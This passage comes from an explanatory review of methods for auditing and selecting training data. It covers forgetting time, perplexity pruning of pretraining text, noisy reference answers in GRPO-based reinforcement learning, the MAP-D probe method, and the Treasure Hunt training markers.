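They describe forgetting time as better than the existing signals on every dataset, but in their own results it comes slightly behind confidence, which needs only one ordinary training run, on CIFAR-10 and behind accuracy on CIFAR-100. Several methods find random label errors fairly easily. In *LiLAW* (2025), a score based on the margin between an image's label and the highest-scoring other class reached 0.968 on CIFAR-100 after only three epochs, with half of the labels corrupted.

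The stronger argument for forgetting time is that its mistakes do less harm than those of learning time. When Maini and colleagues removed the images that the network learned last, test accuracy fell more than when they removed random ones, which suggests that many of the late-learned images were rare but useful. Removing the images that the network forgot first lowered accuracy less than random removal did, and raised it when the labels were noisy.

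Forgetting time is a poor way to find rare examples, however. In a version of CIFAR-100 with subgroups of 32 to 500 images, forgetting time had little relation to subgroup size, while learning time was closely related to it. An auditor would therefore need both measures, looking for rare examples among those the network learns late but doesn't quickly forget. Even then, some rare examples would look mislabeled. A network trained to tell horses from airplanes quickly forgot airplanes on green backgrounds, which are unusual but correctly labeled. The method also depends on the learning rate in the second stage, since a very low rate causes no forgetting and a very high one can make the network forget everything.

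### Pruning text for language models

The first stage of training a language model, called pretraining, uses huge amounts of web text. The model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. No human labels are involved, so noise here means spam, garbled pages and the like. Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, a study by Hooker's group at Cohere, compared three scores for deciding which text to discard:

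| Score | What it measures | Best part to keep | Compared with random pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How improbable a model finds the text | Middle | Better |
| EL2N | Average distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual next token | Middle | About the same |
| Memorization | Share of the next 32 tokens that a model reproduces exactly after reading 32 | Least memorized | About the same |

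Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. If a model gives every token in a passage a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20.

Keeping the easiest text was not the best choice for any of the three scores. Compared with training on everything, keeping the middle half by perplexity improved the new model's perplexity on test text by 0.97%, and keeping the middle 30% improved it by 0.80%. Neither of the other scores beat the full dataset. For a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters, the gain from perplexity pruning reached 1.5%, but even random pruning sometimes beat the full dataset. On six language-understanding tasks, no method was consistently best, and some models trained on pruned data did worse than the one trained on the full dataset.

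Keeping the middle of the ranking discards both rare text and noise, so there is no need to tell them apart. Losing the rare text would hardly change the result of the main test, which averages over text from the same web crawl, where rare kinds of writing have little weight. Marion and colleagues cite evidence that a cruder filter, which removes pages containing blocklisted words, disproportionately removes text from and about minority individuals.

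### Hard problems in reinforcement learning

The same confusion arises when developers train language models to reason. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program compares each final answer with a reference answer. A common algorithm, GRPO, then computes for each attempt

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation,

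and makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

This is common on hard problems. In *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model failed all 64 attempts on 595 of 5,586 competition-style mathematics problems. *POPE* (2026) reports that training stalls on problems with a success rate near zero. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) found that small models trained only on easier problems matched the accuracy of those trained on the full dataset, using about 45% as many training steps.

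An earlier paper, *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025), seems to conflict with this. Three models gained 34 to 39 percentage points when trained on the hardest tenth of a set of grade-school problems, and 3 to 15 when trained on the easiest tenth. But the models still solved many of the hard problems some of the time, so their attempts differed and gave GRPO a training signal. Difficulty depends on the model, and the most useful problems are those it sometimes solves.

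A model may have a success rate of zero on a problem because the problem is too hard or because the reference answer is wrong. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong reference answer "inactive" if the model never produces it. Training on it wastes computation but doesn't reinforce a mistake. A wrong reference answer is "active" if the model sometimes produces it, and training then rewards the mistake.

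Training on mislabeled examples can make a model much less accurate. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in an influential earlier experiment were right. With these removed, training on wrong answers alone gave 8–10% lower accuracy than training on clean data. They also found and corrected human errors in 62% of 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5–12% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones. Tolerance for wrong answers varies, though. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers wrong, but their performance on graph problems suffered at 50%.

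Yang and colleagues use training dynamics to correct wrong reference answers. They replace a reference answer with the model's most frequent answer if that answer is becoming more common and has stayed the same over earlier rounds of training. With half the reference answers wrong and inactive, this raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 36.1 to 44.9. Their theoretical guarantee assumes that the model is initially more likely to give the right answer than the wrong reference answer. If the model increasingly gives the same wrong answer to a hard problem, the rule could replace a correct reference answer with it.

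## Labeling examples by type, in image datasets and language models

Large datasets usually have several kinds of problem at once, and a method designed to find one kind can confuse it with another. *Metadata Archaeology* (Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2022), which Hooker co-wrote, proposed labeling examples by type instead of ranking them on a single scale of difficulty. Its method, Metadata Archaeology via Probe Dynamics (MAP-D), compares how a network learns each example with how it learns small sets of examples of known type. Metadata here means information about an example, such as whether an image is typical of its class or has the wrong label.

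*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020), which presents an earlier method for text, reduces an example's training dynamics to two numbers, the average and standard deviation of the probability that the model gives to the example's label across epochs. Neither number depends on the order of the epochs. If the probabilities over four epochs are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 for one example and 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 for another, both have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, although the model learned the first and forgot the second. MAP-D can distinguish them because it uses the whole curve.

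### How MAP-D works

Siddiqui and colleagues first build probe suites, with 250 training images of each type:

- **Typical:** the images with the highest C-scores.
- **Atypical:** the images with the lowest C-scores.
- **Random label:** ordinary images with randomly chosen labels.
- **Random input:** pure random noise in place of an image, also with a random label.
- **Corrupted:** images with added noise that people can still mostly recognize.

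Some experiments add a sixth type, out-of-distribution images. The network trains on the probes along with the rest of the dataset, because the curves of images left out of training could drift away from those of the training images. At the end of each epoch, the method records the loss on every example. The learning curve of example *i* after *t* epochs is the list

s(*i*) = [loss after epoch 1, loss after epoch 2, …, loss after epoch *t*].

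The distance between two loss curves is the square root of the sum of their squared differences at each epoch. Suppose an image has losses of 2.3, 2.0 and 1.8 over three epochs. A typical probe with losses of 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1 is √(0.8² + 1.6² + 1.7²) ≈ 2.47 away. A random-label probe with losses of 2.6, 2.4 and 2.0 is √(0.3² + 0.4² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.54 away, so the image's loss curve is much closer to that of a mislabeled image.

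MAP-D then finds the *k* nearest probe curves, with *k* = 20, and calculates the share that belongs to each type *m*:

p(*m* | s(*i*)) = (1/*k*) × Σ 1[type of neighbor = *m*],

where the sum runs over the *k* neighbors and 1[…] is 1 if the type matches and 0 if it doesn't. If 13 of the 20 neighbors are random-label probes, five are atypical and two are corrupted, the shares are 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10. An auditor who wants a single type for the image takes the largest share.

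A share of 0.65 can correspond to a much lower than 65% chance that the label is wrong, because the probe suites are the same size however common each type is in the dataset. Suppose there are only two suites, mislabeled and clean, and 13 of an image's 20 neighbors are mislabeled. Curves like that image's are then about 13/7 times as common among mislabeled images as among clean ones. If 5% of the dataset's labels are wrong, the odds that this image's label is wrong are 13/7 × 5/95 ≈ 0.1, a probability of about 9%.

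The shares also add up to 1, so an image that is both atypical and mislabeled can't have a high share for both. An image whose type has no probes still gets assigned one of the existing types.

### Telling the types apart

Siddiqui and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and found that it learned typical images fastest and randomly labeled ones slowest. They then tested MAP-D on another 250 images of each type. Among the four types with the most distinct curves, it identified about 82% correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to about 78% when they added randomly labeled and out-of-distribution images, whose curves overlap.

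Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that MAP-D can't separate types with similar curves. The overlap between mislabeled images and images that belong to none of the classes is unsurprising, because any label on an image of the second type is wrong. The difference still matters to an auditor, who would relabel a mislabeled image but remove one that doesn't belong in the dataset.

The test is easier than a real audit because its typical and atypical images come from the two extremes of the C-score, while most of a dataset lies in between. The test images also have the same artificial defects as the probes. The atypical suite, like the low-C-score images in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, probably includes some real labeling errors, which would make it harder to tell atypical images from mislabeled ones, as an auditor needs to do.

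Siddiqui and colleagues show examples of what MAP-D finds among ImageNet's own images, but don't measure its accuracy on them. Images that match the typical probes mostly show one well-centered object. Those that match the atypical probes show objects in unusual settings or colors, or from unusual angles. The random-label group includes wrongly labeled pictures of digital watches, but also barely visible objects, artistic images and scenes that fit several labels. A reviewer would want to see all of these, but couldn't tell from the type alone which labels to change.

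According to the *Metadata Archaeology* project page, images in the corrupted group are slightly more complex than typical ones and slightly less complex than atypical ones. MAP-D matches them to the corrupted probes because the network learns both at a similar speed, so they need not contain any noise. On real photos, then, some of MAP-D's types work more like levels of difficulty than distinct kinds of example.

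### Correcting wrong labels

Siddiqui and colleagues also used MAP-D to correct labels during training, replacing each label with a mixture:

new label = p(clean) × given label + p(noisy) × predicted label.

If a picture labeled "donkey" has a noisy share of 0.65 and the model predicts "horse", the model trains on a target of 35% donkey and 65% horse. This formula follows *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019). The paper obtains the two probabilities by fitting two overlapping distributions to the images' losses, one for clean labels and one for noisy labels.

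MAP-D generally did about as well as methods made for this task, and at extreme noise it did better than Arazo and colleagues' method. That noise level was almost certainly 90%, because in Arazo and colleagues' own tests, the main version of their method reached 86.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise but only 40.8% at 90%. With 90% of labels replaced at random, about 19% of CIFAR-10's labels and 11% of CIFAR-100's are still correct, because some random labels are right by chance.

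| Method at the highest noise level | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Arazo and colleagues, as tested by Siddiqui and colleagues | 47% | 6.5% |
| MAP-D | 59% | 16.5% |
| Arazo and colleagues' variant for extreme noise, in their own tests | 69.1% | 24.3% |

The last row comes from a separate set of experiments and gives the best accuracy reached during training, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that MAP-D beat only the version of the rival method known to fail at this noise level.

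MAP-D's "clean" probes are a random sample of the underlying data. If Siddiqui and colleagues drew the sample after adding the noise, about four in five of the "clean" CIFAR-10 probes had wrong labels. If they drew it before, MAP-D had access to correct labels, while Arazo and colleagues use no clean data.

MAP-D has a clearer advantage when label correction starts early. Arazo and colleagues train for 105 epochs before correcting any labels. When Siddiqui and colleagues cut this to 10, MAP-D's accuracy hardly changed, but the rival method became much less accurate at high noise. When they replaced MAP-D's shares with a yes-or-no decision about each label, the network was much less robust to noise.

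### Choosing what to train on

Clothing1M has about a million photos of clothes in 14 classes, with many real labeling errors, often between classes that look alike. On this dataset, Siddiqui and colleagues used MAP-D to speed up training without favoring mislabeled examples. From each batch of 320 images, they trained on the 32 with the highest values of

score = [p(clean) + (1 − model's confidence in the label)] / 2.

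An image with a clean share of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.2 scores 0.85. A probably mislabeled image (0.1 and 0.05) and an image the model has already learned (1 and 0.95) both score only 0.525.

Training with MAP-D was nearly ten times as fast as with random selection. MAP-D was about as fast as RHO-Loss, a 2022 method that first trains a separate model to help choose the images. MAP-D also reached higher accuracy, but part of its gain came from choosing at least two images of every class, which RHO-Loss did not do. Siddiqui and colleagues say that this would probably improve RHO-Loss too.

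The tenfold speedup probably refers to training steps, not total computation. To choose 32 images, MAP-D must first compute the loss on all 320. Gradients typically take about twice as much computation as the loss. If computing the loss on one image takes one unit, a step with random selection takes 32 × 3 = 96 units, and a step with MAP-D takes at least 320 + 32 × 2 = 384. With a tenth of the steps, MAP-D would need about 40% as much computation as random selection, a speedup of 2.5.

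### Finding minority groups

Two further tests measured how well MAP-D finds images from minority groups in the Waterbirds and CelebA datasets. Waterbirds consists of composite pictures in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a waterbird on land belongs to a minority. In CelebA, blond men are a minority group. Siddiqui and colleagues compared MAP-D with Just Train Twice, a 2021 method that trains a network briefly, treats the images it still gets wrong as likely minority examples, and trains again with extra weight on them.

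MAP-D found minority images at least as well as Just Train Twice, and did not need repeated training runs to choose when to stop the first stage. But in this test its probes were the entire validation set, whose groups were known, instead of 250 images per type. Just Train Twice also uses known minority examples, to tune its settings, so the comparison is not obviously unfair.

Auditors can use MAP-D to extend group labels from a small dataset to a large one, but not to find a group that nobody thought to include among the probes.

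### How general and cheap it is

MAP-D's main extra work is measuring the loss on every example at the end of each epoch. If this takes a separate pass through the data, it adds roughly a third to the computation needed for training, although the paper and the project page describe the method's overhead as negligible. The random-label, random-input and corrupted probes do add almost no overhead, since a short program can create them for any image dataset.

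The typical and atypical probes are harder to create because they depend on C-scores, which can require training up to 20,000 networks. Siddiqui and colleagues avoided this computation by using scores that other researchers had already published, and their code needs either those or precomputed memorization scores. A hospital with its own collection of X-rays would have no such scores to download.

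The hospital could use a score that takes less compute, such as the average loss over training. But this would define the types by the same loss curves that MAP-D uses to detect them, so good results would be weak evidence that MAP-D works. It would be better to have radiologists choose a few hundred typical and atypical X-rays. This would take a modest amount of work, but the hospital would lose the advantage of probes that need no human labeling.

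Siddiqui and colleagues tested MAP-D only on images and left other kinds of data to future work. *TRIAGE* (2023), which cites MAP-D, audits training data for regression, in which a model predicts a number instead of a class.

### Adding markers to text

For language models, Hooker and colleagues at Cohere instead labeled the training examples with markers in advance and taught the model to use them. In *Treasure Hunt*, D'souza, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) attached markers to 2.7 million examples of instructions and answers in 23 languages. The 90 markers fall into 13 categories, including the subject, task, language, length, format, source and quality of an answer. Some markers came from existing information about the data. Where the subject, task or format was missing, another language model supplied it.

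A question about physics in French, for example, has the markers "domain: sciences" and "language: French". During training, the markers appear both after the question and before the answer. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters to minimize

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log p(answer, all markers | question, remaining markers),

where *N* is the number of examples. The "remaining markers" are those left after a step called dropout. For half of the examples, the researchers removed every marker from the question, and from the others they removed a random half. The answers kept all their markers, so the model had to learn to infer what was missing.

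Without the first kind of dropout, the model could not infer markers for unmarked questions. This table shows how often it gave the right ones:

| Questions stripped of all markers in training | Domain | Task | Format | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3% | 1.9% | 7.3% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 74.9% | 53.6% | 47.4% | 99.2% |
| 70% | 75.1% | 51.4% | 46.8% | 99.1% |

One purpose of dropout is to stop the model from copying the markers in the question. *Beyond URLs* (2025) describes a related problem in pretraining. Putting a page's web address before its text made the training loss fall faster, apparently because the model could copy words from the address. Across the kinds of metadata that improved performance on later tasks, the improvement was not clearly related to the training loss.

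The finished model writes its own markers before answering. The user, or software the user doesn't see, can also set some of them, for instance to ask for a short answer.

### Gains on rare tasks

D'souza and colleagues compared the model with a baseline trained on the same data without markers. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, another language model judged each model's answers against those of Google's Gemma 2 9B. The baseline won 32.1% of the comparisons. The model trained with markers inferred all markers itself and won 37.8%, a gain of 5.7 percentage points. The gain was 9.1 points in subjects that each made up less than 5% of the training data, such as medicine, law and finance.

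The gap between common and rare subjects is less certain than it appears. The paper gives 5.7 points as the gain both over all requests and in common subjects, but the overall gain should be higher if rare subjects gained more. Also, if there were only 50 requests in rare subjects, the 9.1-point gain there would amount to just four or five more wins.

Programming tasks show a similar pattern. Writing new code made up 75.8% of the programming data, while repairing code and translating it between programming languages were rare. The share of problems solved on the first attempt rose by up to 14.1% for repair, 6.5% for translation and 3.2% for writing new code. These are relative gains, so the same absolute improvement produces a larger figure when the starting score is lower. An increase of two percentage points is a 10% gain from a score of 20% but a 4% gain from a score of 50%. Part of the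 advantage on rare tasks could therefore come from measuring relative gains.

The markers had their largest effect on length. In a test that set a maximum length for each answer, the results were:

| Model | Answers over the limit | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No markers | 36.58% | 14.36% |
| Markers inferred by the model | 24.74% | 19.48% |
| Length marker set to the limit | 1.25% | 21.22% |
| Markers set by a second language model | 0.75% | 21.85% |

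None of the training questions asked for a particular length, so the model learned to control length from the markers alone. Markers also raised the share of answers entirely in the requested language, from 68.6% to about 79% on average across 14 languages, although the share fell for Turkish.

Quality markers may offer an alternative to data pruning, because a developer can keep a poor example and mark it as poor, so that the model learns from it without imitating it by default. Changing the quality marker from lowest to highest raised the model's win rate against the baseline from 48.21% to 56.5%. However, the scoring model that judged the outputs had also assigned the quality markers in the training data. The test therefore shows that the marker controls the qualities this scoring model rewards, which may differ from those people would prefer.

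### Better performance is not an audit

*Treasure Hunt* aims to improve answers on the long tail, while MAP-D and VoG aim to help people find problems in it. A model that repairs code 14% more often still fails on some repairs, and the markers don't show which ones. They also don't show whether a particular training example is wrong, beyond a general quality score.

Markers could still help an auditor by supplying group labels, which Hooker had sought alternatives to because of their cost. Once a language model has tagged every example by subject, task and language, an auditor can easily split the error rate by any of these. Mistakes in the tags would carry over into the audit, and groups the designers left out would have no tag, such as blond men in a dataset tagged only by sex and age.

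Combinations of markers are also hard to test. Ten subjects, 14 tasks and 23 languages give 3,220 combinations, and a benchmark of 500 requests can cover less than a sixth of them. An auditor would need to collect new test questions to learn whether the model gives reliable medical explanations in Hindi, for example.
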